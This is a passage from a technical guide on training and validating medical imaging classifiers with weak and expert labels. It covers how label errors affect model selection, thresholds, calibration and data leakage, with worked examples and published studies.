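An easy first check is to train a network to predict the annotation source from the image. If it does no better than chance, a source shortcut is unlikely. It will usually do better than chance, but that shows only that a shortcut is available. In Compton and colleagues' experiments, networks trained to detect disease in one collection also captured enough information to distinguish collections that weren't in their training data. The check also can't detect a difference in labelling rules between sources with similar images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) goes further by separating changes in prevalence from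 changes in the images, but its categories don't include a change in the labelling rule.

To find differences in labelling between sources, the developer needs some cases from each source with both expert and weak labels. The same experts should label all of these cases, because otherwise differences between experts may look like differences between hospitals. The developer can use the cases to estimate each source's error rates and to check whether the classifier gives different scores to patients with the same expert label at different hospitals. This comparison can miss rare errors, since 100 random cases from a hospital where 5% of patients have the disease will include only about five diseased patients. It will also miss any mistake that the experts share with the labeller.

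Reporting the AUC within each source as well as for the pool helps reveal whether recognising the hospital has inflated a classifier's pooled AUC. This comparison exposed the inflated AUC in Zech and colleagues' study. Within a hospital, a classifier can still rely on shortcuts, such as a chest drain or a portable scanner used mainly for very sick patients. It can also score higher by copying a labeller's mistakes if the same labeller supplies both the training and test labels for a source.

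Developers can also hold out one source at a time, training on all the others and testing on the one left out. Cohen and colleagues used this check because a network trained on every collection had done better than almost all the networks trained on a single collection. They attribute that result to the network having trained on data from the same source as each test, rather than to it handling new sources better.

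A poor score on a held-out source doesn't show whether the patients, the scanner or the labelling rule caused it. A good score can also mislead if the sources share a labeller, as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR do. If all the expert labels come from one hospital, holding out that hospital leaves only weak labels for training, so the check no longer tests the mix of labels that the developer plans to use.

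## Can a weakly labelled validation set choose the right model?

A developer with 500 expert labels may want to keep them all for training and testing, and use weak labels to choose between models. Choosing a model is easier than measuring its performance, because every score can be wrong as long as the best model still scores highest. Whether it does depends mainly on what kind of errors the weak labels contain.

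### Random errors mostly preserve the ranking

Suppose a labeller gives the wrong answer for a random share *e* of cases, at the same rate for diseased and healthy patients. A model's answer matches the weak label if both are right or both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, the first has a probability of *a*(1 − *e*) and the second a probability of (1 − *a*)*e*. Adding them gives

measured accuracy = (1 − 2*e*) × true accuracy + *e*.

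If the label error rate *e* is 0.3, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a measured accuracy of 66%, and one with 85% has 64%. Both measurements are far too low, but the better model still scores higher, as it will for any *e* below 0.5. The gap between them shrinks from five points to two, but chance variation doesn't shrink with it, so detecting the difference takes about six times as many cases as it would with correct labels ((1/0.4)² ≈ 6).

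The AUC is more forgiving, because the two error rates needn't be equal. Let *v* be the share of positive weak labels that are correct, as before, and *u* the share of negative weak labels that belong to diseased patients. Measuring the AUC means comparing a random case with a positive label and a random case with a negative one. With probability *v*(1 − *u*), the first patient is diseased and the second healthy, as the labels imply, and the first scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability (1 − *v*)*u* it is the other way round, and the chance is 1 minus the true AUC. In all other pairs the patients have the same true class, so the chance is one half. Combining these gives

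measured AUC = 0.5 + (*v* − *u*) × (true AUC − 0.5).

Random errors therefore shrink every AUC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, *v* − *u*, and the models keep their order if a positive label makes disease more likely than a negative one does. For the earlier labeller with error rates of 10% and 2%, this factor is about 0.82 at a prevalence of 10%, so true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85 become 0.83 and 0.79.

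Accuracy doesn't have this protection. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a labeller misses a random 40% of them but never marks a healthy patient as diseased. One model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so its true accuracy is 90%. Another has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so its true accuracy is 88%. Measured against the weak labels, the first model's expected accuracy is 83.6% and the second's is 86.4%. The less sensitive model scores higher because the weak labels count detecting a diseased patient the labeller missed as an error, which cancels most of the accuracy gained from higher sensitivity.

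In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved that accuracy on weak labels can still be reliable for choosing a model under three conditions. The labelling errors must depend only on the true class, the correct label must be the most likely weak label for each class, and the candidates must include a perfect classifier. That classifier then also has the highest accuracy on weak labels, and any model that comes close to this maximum must be close to perfect. The third condition is the hardest to meet in medicine. The example above meets the first two, but accuracy on weak labels still ranks the models in the wrong order because neither is perfect.

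Chen and colleagues also calculate that 1,000 weakly labelled validation cases are enough to keep sampling error small. With 99% probability, the observed accuracy overstates the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of such cases by no more than 4.8 points. This limit applies to one model fixed in advance, not to the best of many. If *e* is 0.3, a difference of 4.8 points in measured accuracy also corresponds to 12 points of true accuracy.

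In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) examined how far the guarantee extends. They prove that label errors preserve the ranking of models by accuracy for every possible set of models and data only if the errors are random, equally frequent for every class and every case, and rare enough that the correct label remains the most likely. For other kinds of error, the guarantee also depends on the models. For example, if the error rate varies from case to case, the best model is certain to score highest only if the models' performance is uncorrelated with where the labeller errs. Toner and Storkey point out that this is doubtful for models trained on the same labeller's output.

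### Systematic errors can reverse the ranking

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 cases, of which 200 are diseased. The labeller marks the 60 subtle diseased cases as healthy and labels the rest correctly, so 94% of the labels are right. The table shows how many cases each of two models flags as diseased.

| | Cases | Weak label | Model A flags | Model B flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious disease | 140 | Diseased | 126 | 126 |
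| Subtle disease | 60 | Healthy | 54 | 3 |
| Healthy | 800 | Healthy | 40 | 40 |

Model A classifies 940 of the 1,000 cases correctly, including 54 of the 60 with subtle disease, so its true accuracy is 94.0%. Model B classifies 889 correctly, including only three of those 60, so its true accuracy is 88.9%. But the weak labels mark all 60 subtle cases as disease-free, so a model is scored as correct on them only when it misses the disease. A misses six and B misses 57, which gives A a measured accuracy of 89.2% and B 94.3%. The developer would therefore choose B, the model that misses nearly all subtle disease.

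If the 60 errors had fallen at random among the 200 diseased patients, A's expected accuracy would still have been 89.2%, but B's would have been 87.2%, so A would have been chosen.

Changing the metric doesn't help here. Against the weak labels, both models have a sensitivity of 90%, but B has a higher specificity (95.0%, compared with 89.1% for A). B also has a higher measured AUC when the yes-or-no answers are treated as scores (0.925, compared with 0.895 for A), even though its true AUC is about 0.80 and A's is 0.925.

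Two models' accuracies can differ only because of the cases on which the models disagree. If A and B give the same answers on the obvious and healthy cases, they disagree only on cases of subtle disease, where every weak label is wrong. The overall error rate of 6% is therefore a poor guide to whether the weak labels can be used to choose between the models. An expert could settle this comparison by reading only the cases on which A and B disagree, of which there are fewer than 60.

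Training on this labeller's output would produce roughly model B, while training on enough expert labels might produce model A. Weak validation labels therefore favour the weakly trained model, just as weak test labels do.

Toner and Storkey call label errors "class-preserving" if, for every case, the most likely weak label is also the most likely true label. The subtle cases break this condition. The tiny old bleeds in the London brain scans would also break it if radiologists leave them out of reports more often than they mention them.

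### Choosing when to stop training

Many validation decisions are easier than choosing between A and B. In early stopping, for example, the developer mainly needs to pick a checkpoint from after the network has learned common patterns but before it memorises wrong labels. The checkpoints come from the same run and share most of their systematic errors.

Toner and Storkey tested whether weak validation labels can be used to decide when to stop training. They trained neural networks with six loss functions on each of ten datasets of handwritten characters, clothing and everyday objects, with artificial errors in both the training and validation labels. Weak validation labels worked about as well as correct ones in 93% of the combinations of dataset and loss function, including many with errors that their theory doesn't cover. On one set of handwritten digits, ordinary training reached 34.2%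 accuracy when run to the end, 88.4% when stopped using weak validation labels and 88.3% when stopped using correct ones.

Here, "about as well" means that weak validation had the higher average or that the uncertainty ranges from three runs overlapped. By this loose standard, an average of 53.9% in one combination counts as matching 75.1%, because the weak-validation runs varied so much. The result also may not extend beyond neural networks. When the candidates were decision trees of different depths, and 42% of labels had changed to one particular wrong class, the depth chosen on weak labels had an accuracy 18% below the best.

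Chen and colleagues found a similar result with real label errors, using a million clothing photographs with labels from the web. A checkpoint chosen on weak labels was 69.1% accurate, and one chosen on correct labels was 69.0% accurate. The final checkpoints in the same runs were only about one percentage point worse, so there was little to gain from choosing well.

Results on medical images are more mixed. LNMBench, the benchmark of training methods for faulty labels, also recorded which checkpoint a developer would have chosen using weak validation labels. The table shows the test accuracy of ordinary training.

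| Images and label errors | Best checkpoint | Chosen on weak labels | Average of last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, 50% random errors | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Tissue, 50% image-dependent errors | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| DRTiD (retina), real errors | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Kaggle DR+ (retina), real errors | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| CheXpert, real errors | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

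Half the tissue labels can be wrong without misleading the choice of checkpoint because the errors are spread evenly across nine classes. Among images of any one class, the correct label keeps 50% and each wrong label gets only about 6%. When the errors depend on the image, the chosen checkpoint is again close to the best available, but that best checkpoint is 17 points worse. A validation set can only choose among the checkpoints that training has produced, and all of them may have learned the labeller's mistakes.

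On CheXpert, selecting a checkpoint with weak validation labels gave a result almost nine points below the best checkpoint, and taking one of the last checkpoints would have been better. The gap was larger for SCE, which reached 49.0% at its best checkpoint but 38.2% at the selected one. Across eleven methods, counting ordinary training as one, weak validation did worse than the last five rounds in four cases.

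These gaps are somewhat too large because Ma and colleagues used the test set itself to identify the best checkpoint, so part of that checkpoint's lead is luck. The gaps also don't show why CheXpert was worse than the retinal datasets. CheXpert's labeller makes systematic errors, and the researchers also applied different rules to the training and test labels, counting every "uncertain" training label as negative but "uncertain, likely" test labels as positive.

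Developers can also use an early-stopping rule that needs no validation labels. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, by Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), describes one called Label Wave. After each pass through the training data, it counts the cases whose predicted class has changed since the previous pass. The count falls while the network learns general patterns and rises again when it starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its other predictions. The rule smooths the counts by averaging and stops training at the first minimum.

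In Yuan and colleagues' main tests, the checkpoint chosen by Label Wave was within one percentage point of the best checkpoint's accuracy. In two of those tests, its average accuracy was slightly higher than the best checkpoint's. That can't happen within the same runs, so the comparison is probably not exact. Label Wave also frees the validation cases for training. On everyday photographs with 40% random label errors, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% when 5% of the data went to validation and 77.4% when 30% did.

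None of these tests used medical images, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule fails in some settings. Systematic errors are a likely weakness, as they are for co-teaching, because a network that learns them early may never show the burst of changing predictions that the rule relies on. Label Wave also can't compare different models or set a decision threshold.

### Choosing between training settings

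Developers use validation sets to choose settings such as the learning rate, as well as to decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this wider use on eight English text datasets, none of them clinical, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable. The weak labels came mostly from simple rules, such as keyword searches. The researchers trained language models by several methods and chose the settings using reliable human labels, weak labels or random selection.

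With reliable validation labels, every method produced models more accurate than the weak labels they had learned from. The models were barely better than the weak labels, and no better than models with random settings, when the validation labels were also weak. This result is worse than those for neural networks in the previous experiments, and the kind of labelling error probably explains much of the difference. If a rule marks every review containing "great" as favourable, a model that has learned only to look for "great" will get a perfect score on labels from that rule.

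A few reliable labels were enough to fix this. Performance usually levelled off at about 30 validation cases per class, or about 200 sentences for finding names in text. Zhu and colleagues also found that training directly on those labels often worked better than using them for validation. On most of the datasets, a model trained only on reliable labels needed just 10 to 20 cases per class to outperform one of the best weak-label methods, which used the same cases for validation.

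Training on the weak labels first and then on the reliable ones also worked well. This simple approach did as well as more elaborate methods given the same second stage. The reliable labels helped most when they included enough cases that the weak-labelling rules had got wrong. Performance fell substantially when more than 70% of the reliable labels agreed with the weak ones, because those cases add nothing to what the model has already learned.

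These language models needed so few cases because they had already learned a great deal about English from other text. A medical image network may start with much less relevant knowledge, so 10 or 30 cases per class is not a safe target for a hospital. Zhu and colleagues note that they didn't test weak labels from large language models, which now make far fewer crude mistakes than keyword rules. The warning about choosing settings on a labeller's own output applies more broadly than the specific numbers.

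### The 2026 knee MRI challenge

In 2026, the Radiological Society of North America ran a competition to detect 12 findings on knee MRI. Entrants received 4,407 training studies with radiology reports in at least nine languages, but only 58 studies had expert labels, set by two musculoskeletal radiologists and an adjudicator. One entrant, Kooklan (2026), compared labels derived from the reports with the expert labels in *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*.

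The weak labels came from a public file of results from running a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, on every report. For each finding, the model gave a probability and recorded whether the report described it as present, described it as absent or didn't mention it. This table compares the reports with the expert labels for seven of the findings in the 58 studies.

| Finding | Present according to experts | Report: present / absent / not mentioned | Report: present, experts: absent | AUC of report labels |
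|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cruciate ligament tear | 24 | 23 / 1 / 0 | 0 of 34 | 0.996 |
| Medial collateral ligament tear | 9 | 7 / 2 / 0 | 0 of 49 | 0.992 |
| Osteoarthritis behind the kneecap | 21 | 10 / 6 / 5 | 0 of 37 | 0.945 |
| Bone bruise | 19 | 17 / 1 / 1 | 15 of 39 | 0.865 |
| Baker's cyst (a swelling behind the knee) | 12 | 8 / 3 / 1 | 2 of 46 | 0.831 |
| Effusion (excess fluid in the joint) | 35 | 18 / 13 / 4 | 2 of 23 | 0.820 |
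| Synovitis (inflamed joint lining) | 27 | 11 / 2 / 14 | 3 of 31 | 0.783 |

The reports were nearly perfect for torn ligaments, which are often the reason for the scan. They were much less reliable for effusion, mostly because they called it absent rather than leaving it out. The radiologists who wrote them probably required more fluid than the experts did before calling it an effusion. Synovitis was mostly left out rather than called absent, with no mention in 14 of the 27 cases. Bone bruises had many apparent false positives. Kooklan suggests that the language model may have counted other descriptions of swollen bone marrow as bruises, but didn't check the texts.

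The reports recorded osteoarthritis behind the kneecap in fewer than half of the true cases, yet the AUC is 0.945. The language model had given many of the missed cases a slightly raised probability, with a median of 0.18 compared with 0.07 for knees without the finding. Yes-or-no labels would have lost this difference.

A public image model trained on the same report labels agreed with the experts about as well as the reports did, with an average AUC over the 12 findings of 0.896, compared with 0.892 for the reports. The model was better than the reports on effusion (0.957) and bone bruises (0.947) and worse on torn ligaments. Because it was trained on thousands of reports, its prediction for one knee didn't depend on whether one radiologist had mentioned an effusion. Averaging the model's predictions with the report labels raised the AUC to 0.927.

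#### An adjustment that fitted the reports

Kooklan could judge any change to a model against either the 58 expert-labelled studies or the reports' 39,248 explicit statements that a finding was present or absent. The larger number of statements makes much smaller differences detectable.

An adjustment for the scanner improved AUC slightly when measured against the report labels, but not consistently when measured against the expert labels. For each scanner group, Kooklan used half of the studies to calculate how often each finding was present in the report labels, then added a small multiple of that rate to the model's scores in the other half. The adjustment raised the average AUC against the report labels by 0.003 for all three sets of predictions tested. Against the expert labels, the change ranged from −0.003 to +0.002.

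The scanner used can partly indicate which hospital a scan came from, and radiologists at one hospital may mention a finding more readily than those at another. The adjustment could therefore help a model predict what the radiologist would write without helping it detect what is in the knee. A developer who chose models only by their agreement with the reports would have kept the adjustment.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. A change of 0.003 is too small to distinguish from no change with 58 studies, so the adjustment may have helped when measured against the expert labels too. Some of the differences between scanners also reflect real differences between patients. When Kooklan removed the scanner groups' average scores entirely, agreement with the experts fell by 0.038 to 0.049.

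Two other teams had similar experiences, according to Kooklan. The fifth-placed team found that when the same hospitals supplied both training and validation cases, the AUC measured against reports rose by 0.019, but there was no gain on the 58 expert-labelled studies. The seventh-placed team found that hospitals reported synovitis differently and corrected for this by scanner model.

#### Better labels, but not a better model

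Kooklan also trained one network on the report labels and another on the average of the report labels and the image model's predictions, which agreed better with the experts. In cross-validation, where each study is scored by a network that didn't train on it, the second network had an AUC of 0.876 against the expert labels, compared with 0.857 for the first. On the larger part of the competition's hidden test set, the first network did better, scoring 0.877 compared with 0.872 for the second.

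The apparent gain may have come from leakage. The image model's creators had split the studies differently, so some of the predictions used as training labels could have come from models developed using the validation studies and their reports. The software also changed between the two training runs. In the only comparison with matching software, the difference was within the variation between runs. Expert labels in the validation set don't protect against leakage or software differences.

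Eight of the ten highest-ranked teams later published their methods, and seven of those eight gave a language model the training images as well as the reports. Adding the images raised the AUC of the second-placed team's labels, measured against the 58 expert-labelled studies, from 0.899 to 0.942, and from 0.806 to 0.975 for effusion. But all eight teams had used the same 58 studies to compare versions of their labels, so the gains are probably overstated.

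The whole analysis is exploratory, as Kooklan says. Each finding had only 9 to 35 positive cases among the 58 studies, so an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.08. Kooklan compared many variants on those studies, mostly without correcting for multiple comparisons. The challenge released only the final expert labels, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between reports and experts is ordinary disagreement between radiologists. It is also unclear whether the experts had seen the reports. Kooklan's networks scored well below the winning entry's 0.960, so a stronger model might respond differently to the same changes.

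### Thresholds and calibration

Even when weak labels rank the models correctly, they can lead to a bad decision threshold. In 10,000 patients, the labeller with random error rates of 10% and 2% gives 1,080 positive labels, of which 900 are right. A developer who wants 90% sensitivity will lower the threshold until the model flags 972 of those 1,080 patients.

Suppose a validation set labels 1,080 patients as diseased, but 180 of them are healthy and were mislabelled at random. If the developer sets the threshold to catch 90% of the labelled cases, the model must flag 972 of them. Even if it flags all 900 diseased patients, it must also flag 72 of the 180 healthy ones. Because the errors are random, those 180 resemble other healthy patients, so the model will flag about 40% of healthy patients in general. With correct labels, the developer could have chosen a much higher threshold and still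 caught 90% of the disease.

Systematic errors can push the threshold the other way. In the example with subtle disease, model A seems to raise 94 false alarms, but 54 of those patients have the disease. A developer who raises the threshold to remove false alarms will probably miss these patients first, since subtle cases tend to score lower than obvious ones.

Calibration has the same problem. A network trained on weak labels learns the probability that the labeller would give a positive label, which is the *q* in the forward correction. If the labeller misses a random 30% of diseased patients and never marks a healthy one as diseased, a patient with an 80% chance of disease gets a score of 0.56. The patients are still ranked in the same order, so the error does not affect the AUC. But a threshold of 0.5 now corresponds to a true probability of 71%, so the classifier will not flag a patient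 whose chance of disease is 70%.

A calibration check against weak labels can miss this completely, because a score of 0.56 matches the share of such patients with a positive label. The check can also raise a false alarm. Kooklan's network had an average calibration error of 0.33 for synovitis when measured against the reports' explicit statements, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 for the other findings. Radiologists rarely mention synovitis unless they see it, so it was recorded as present in 82% of the 604 reports that mentioned it. The network had learned from all the studies, including those with no mention, and gave much lower probabilities. The large error therefore reflects when radiologists mention synovitis more than it reflects a fault in the network.

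If the errors are random and the developer knows both error rates, they can convert *q* back into *p* and correct the threshold. But estimating those rates requires expert labels, and testing the corrected threshold requires a separate set of them. Kooklan set thresholds on the same 58 studies used to calculate sensitivity and specificity, and presented those figures only as a description of how well the network ranked the patients.

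## How should the expert-labelled cases be divided?

Suppose a hospital has 20,000 chest X-ray studies with weak labels, and experts have also labelled 1,000 of them. A developer might split all the studies at random, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The test set would then hold 2,000 studies, but only about 100 would have expert labels. If the disease is present in 10% of studies, about ten of those 100 would be positive, and each one the classifier missed would lower its measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points.

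If the developer instead scored the classifier on all 2,000 test studies, using the weak label wherever there is no expert label, 95% of the labels would come from the labeller. In the earlier example of subtle disease, model B scored higher than model A against the weak labels, even though B missed nearly all of the subtle disease. With experts supplying 5% of the labels, B would still score about 94.0% and A, the better model, 89.4%.

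About 800 expert-labelled cases would go to the training set. They would make up only 5% of it and would have little influence unless the developer gave them extra weight.

### Four ways to divide the expert labels

The developer can do better by deciding separately where the expert labels go and where the weak labels go.

| Where the expert labels go | What this protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
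| Test set only | The final measurement, which uses every expert label | The developer has to choose the model and threshold on weak labels |
| Validation and test sets | The final measurement, the choice of model and the threshold | Training can't correct the labeller's systematic errors |
| Training, validation and test sets | All of the above, and training can correct some systematic errors | Each set is small |
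| Test set, with cross-validation on the rest | The same, and every development case serves for both training and validation | More computing, more routes for leakage, and no validation score for the final model |

Kreutzer and colleagues put all their human-checked labels in the test set. This is reasonable if the weak labels are nearly perfect, as the knee MRI reports were for torn ligaments. Otherwise the developer may choose the wrong model and will probably set a poor threshold. The developer may also be tempted to change the model after seeing the test results, since they are the only reliable ones, which would turn the test set into a validation set.

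Putting expert labels in both the validation and test sets, as Irvin and colleagues did for CheXpert, removes that temptation. But it doesn't help if every candidate network has learned the labeller's mistakes.

Using some expert labels for training addresses this directly, and Zhu and colleagues found that it was often the better use of a few reliable labels. *Stronger Than You Think*, a 2025 follow-up to their study, counts weak labels as useful only if they lead to a significantly better model than training on the reliable validation labels alone does.

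### An example with 1.7 million photographs

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) kept their best labels for validation and testing. Their network graded diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative.

| Set | Photographs | People | Source of the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
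| Training | 1,665,151 | 238,610 | Screening-programme graders, ophthalmologists and final-year trainees |
| Validation | 3,737 | 2,643 | Three retina specialists, with adjudication |
| Test | 1,958 | About 1,000 | Three retina specialists, with adjudication |

The training grades were of mixed quality. Ophthalmologists had graded some of the photographs, but graders at EyePACS, a network of screening clinics, gave a single grade to all three photographs of an eye. The researchers copied that grade to each photograph, even though the damage might be visible in only one. They gave the model separate outputs for the EyePACS grades and the ophthalmologists' grades, which is one of the methods described earlier for combining annotation sources.

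Three retina specialists independently graded each photograph in the validation and test sets, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. This was slow, but the validation set was only about 0.2% the size of the training set.

Adjudication changed many of the grades. The three specialists' first grades on the test set had sensitivities of 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% for moderate or worse disease, measured against the final consensus. A majority vote of the three reached 88.1%, missing 25 of the 210 cases, which the specialists identified only through discussion. These sensitivities may be too high, since each specialist helped to set the consensus.

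Three other ophthalmologists also graded the test set, and their majority vote had a sensitivity of 83.8%. The most common reason it differed from the consensus was that they had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels (36% of differences). Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the camera lens that looked like disease. The same dust can appear in many photographs, causing a systematic error that a majority vote may not remove.

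#### What the adjudicated labels revealed

Microaneurysms are also why better labels can change a design decision, such as image resolution. An earlier version of the network took images of 299 by 299 pixels, in which a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. At 779 by 779 pixels, a spot that had filled one pixel covers nearly seven. For mild or worse disease, the higher resolution increased the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when Krause and colleagues scored the network against the adjudicated grades, but only slightly when they used the specialists' majority vote. The vote had probably missed many of these small spots, so the network's correct detections counted as errors.

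This didn't happen for moderate or worse disease, where higher resolution alone raised the AUC from 0.942 to 0.960 against the adjudicated grades and from 0.952 to 0.978 against the majority vote. The gain was larger against the majority vote, even though its labels were worse. The benefit of adjudication was clear only for the mildest disease, which human graders miss the most.

The final network reached an AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse disease against the adjudicated grades. The abstract of the journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives the starting AUC as 0.934, rather than 0.942, and attributes the gain to the adjudicated validation set and the higher resolution. But the researchers also added training data, changed the network design, searched more widely for good settings and averaged ten networks. They also used the adjudicated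 validation set to decide when to stop training the older network, so comparing the two networks doesn't isolate the effect of that set. To isolate it, they would have had to tune the same network once on adjudicated grades and once on ordinary ones.

The study is still a good model of how to set a threshold. The researchers chose thresholds on the validation set to reach a high target sensitivity. On the test set, the network detected 97.1% of cases of moderate or worse disease, with a specificity of 92.3%. Of its 123 false alarms, 75 were in patients with mild disease.

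Two details are worth doing differently. The specialists used a broader definition of macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) for the validation set than for the test set, so some of the network's 97 false alarms for that condition may be due to the change in definition. Krause and colleagues also confirm that no test patient appeared in the development data, but they don't say whether they kept the validation patients out of the training set.

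### Cross-validation with few expert labels

Few developers can adjudicate more than 5,000 photographs. A developer with 500 expert-labelled development cases, 50 of them diseased, might use a fixed split of 300 for training and 200 for validation. The developer would then set the threshold using about 20 diseased cases.

Five-fold cross-validation makes better use of the same cases. The developer divides the 500 into five groups, or folds, of 100 and trains five networks. Each network trains on the weak labels and a different set of four folds, then scores the remaining fold. Every expert-labelled case gets a score from a network that never trained on it, so the developer can use all 50 diseased patients to choose the settings and threshold.

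Cross-validation is a way to choose settings and estimate performance. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a tutorial for health care, warns against treating it as a way to produce a finished model. After choosing the settings, the developer retrains a final model on all the development cases.

*Deep learning-based multiclass classification for the diagnosis of hand arthritis* describes a study that followed this sequence. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation on 1,001 X-rays from three hospitals to choose a type of network, then retrained it on all of them. They tested the retrained network once on 178 images from another hospital, without adjusting any threshold.

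Like any validation score, the cross-validation score of the winning settings tends to be too high. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, 2019) found in simulations that ordinary cross-validation gave strongly biased estimates when samples were small. They had noticed that studies using machine learning to identify autism tended to report higher accuracy when they had fewer participants, even though one would expect less training data to lower accuracy.

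A separate test set solves this problem. If there are too few patients for one, nested cross-validation is the next best option. In *Prompting is not enough*, Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it when detecting 12 kinds of behaviour, such as explaining risks, in recorded conversations between surgeons and the families of 19 children. An outer loop held out each patient in turn, and an inner five-fold cross-validation on the other 18 supplied the scores for setting thresholds, so the held-out patient didn't influence the thresholds. However, the researchers had developed their whole approach on the same 19 patients, and they note that their uncertainty ranges don't account for this.

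### When one patient is on both sides of the split

All these designs fail if images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. A network can then recognise the patient's anatomy and recall the label without detecting the disease. To measure how much this matters, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) cut brain scans into two-dimensional slices and compared splitting the data by patient with splitting it by slice in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. The table compares their results with those of two newer studies.

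| Task | What the training and test sets shared | Score with patients kept apart | Score with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, 200 people | Slices of the same brain | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Parkinson's disease, 200 people | Slices of the same brain | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Random labels, 200 people | Slices of the same brain | 49–53% | 94–96% |
| Type of brain tumour, 233 people | Slices of the same brain | 92–95% | 97–98% |
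| Eight eye categories | The patient's other eye | AUC 0.913 | AUC 0.925 |

Splitting by slice made the Parkinson's networks look almost perfect, although they were no better than guessing. In the third row, Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random label, so the labels were unrelated to disease. With leakage, the networks still scored about 95%, which was only possible by recognising individual people.

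The tumour results come from *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026). Leakage raised the four networks' balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across the tumour types) by only 3.2 to 4.6 points, partly because they already scored above 92% without it, which left little room for inflation. A tumour is also much easier to see on a single slice than early Parkinson's disease, so recognising the patient helped the networks less.

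Leakage also made the tumour networks' probabilities look more reliable. One network's average calibration error fell from 0.032 to 0.003, so a developer might have concluded that it didn't need recalibration. A different network also scored best, but this change didn't recur when Li and Oluwadare repeated the experiment with new random splits.

Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare the harm from leakage with the harm from weak labels in their eye study, *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*. Having a patient's other eye in the training set raised the AUC by 0.012 on average over three random splits. The advantage disappeared on test patients with neither eye in training. Many earlier studies of this collection had copied each patient's diagnoses to both eyes, although about half of the recorded diseases affected only one.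 Training on these copied labels lowered the AUC from 0.911 to 0.884, a loss more than twice as large as the gain from leakage.

Leakage is common as well as harmful. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* reviewed 44 studies and found that only two met all three of its conditions for credible results.

### Leakage through labels, reports and pretraining

Keeping patients apart isn't enough when one model supplies labels for another, because information about test patients can then reach the classifier indirectly.

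In the simplest case, a developer improves the labeller by comparing its output with the expert labels of all 1,000 cases, including the test set. The labeller will then suit the test cases unusually well, which can affect the classifier because it learns from the labeller's labels. This effect is probably small if the developer only chooses between two prompts, but the labeller's measured accuracy will still be too high. The developer should write the rules or prompt using only development patients' reports, and freeze them before running the labeller on any test report.

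Labelled examples in a prompt can cause subtler leakage, as Modenesi and colleagues found when they checked their own work. In one version of their system, they gave a language model four labelled examples before it judged each conversation, then trained a second model on its answers. They never took the examples from the patient whose conversation was being judged.

Suppose an example from patient 7 was in the prompt for patient 12. When patient 7 was the test patient, the second model trained on the answers for patient 12, which depended on patient 7's label. This leakage affected 3 of the 19 outer folds. Modenesi and colleagues excluded the results and did not estimate how much the leakage had changed them. To avoid the leakage, a developer has to choose the examples again in every fold, using only that fold's training patients.

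The same problem can arise with a teacher model, a network whose predictions serve as labels for another. A developer might train a teacher on all 500 expert-labelled development cases, use it to relabel the weak cases, and then cross-validate a new network on the same 500. Although the new network never trains on the fold used to test it, some of its labels come from a teacher that did. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, lists labels generated from the full dataset as a source of leakage for this reason. The remedy is to train a separate teacher for each of the five folds, leaving that fold out of its training data.

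A teacher model can pass on test answers to a model trained on its output, though how much this happens in medical imaging is unknown. In a deliberately extreme experiment, described in *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a teacher on the answers to a difficult science test, then trained a small language model on the teacher's output for other questions. The small model scored 74% on the test, compared with 26% without the teacher.

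#### Duplicated reports and images

A radiologist may copy most of an earlier report when a follow-up scan looks the same, and one report may cover two scans. Splitting by study could then put much of the same text in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient prevents this if the patient identifiers are reliable.

Public collections often aren't divided by patient. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a popular set of brain MRI slices that people had reassembled from older collections without the patient identifiers. Of the set's 1,600 test images, 201 could be matched to an original release that still had the identifiers. For 192 of those 201 (95.5%), the training set contained another slice from the same patient.

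Mixing expert and weak labels can also put the same image in both the training and test sets, because researchers often produce expert labels by relabelling part of an existing public collection. For example, someone who combines ChestX-ray14 with a relabelled subset of it may train on an X-ray with its weak label and test on the same X-ray with its expert label.

Software can find exact copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each image's pixels and looking for matches. Li and Oluwadare did this, then compared small versions of the images to look for near-copies. They found no exact copies, but leakage still improved their networks' results because different slices of one brain look so alike. Searching for duplicates therefore can't replace splitting the data by patient.

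#### Pretraining on test patients

Many developers start from a foundation model, a network that someone else has trained on a very large dataset. That dataset may include the developer's test patients, especially if the test set is public.

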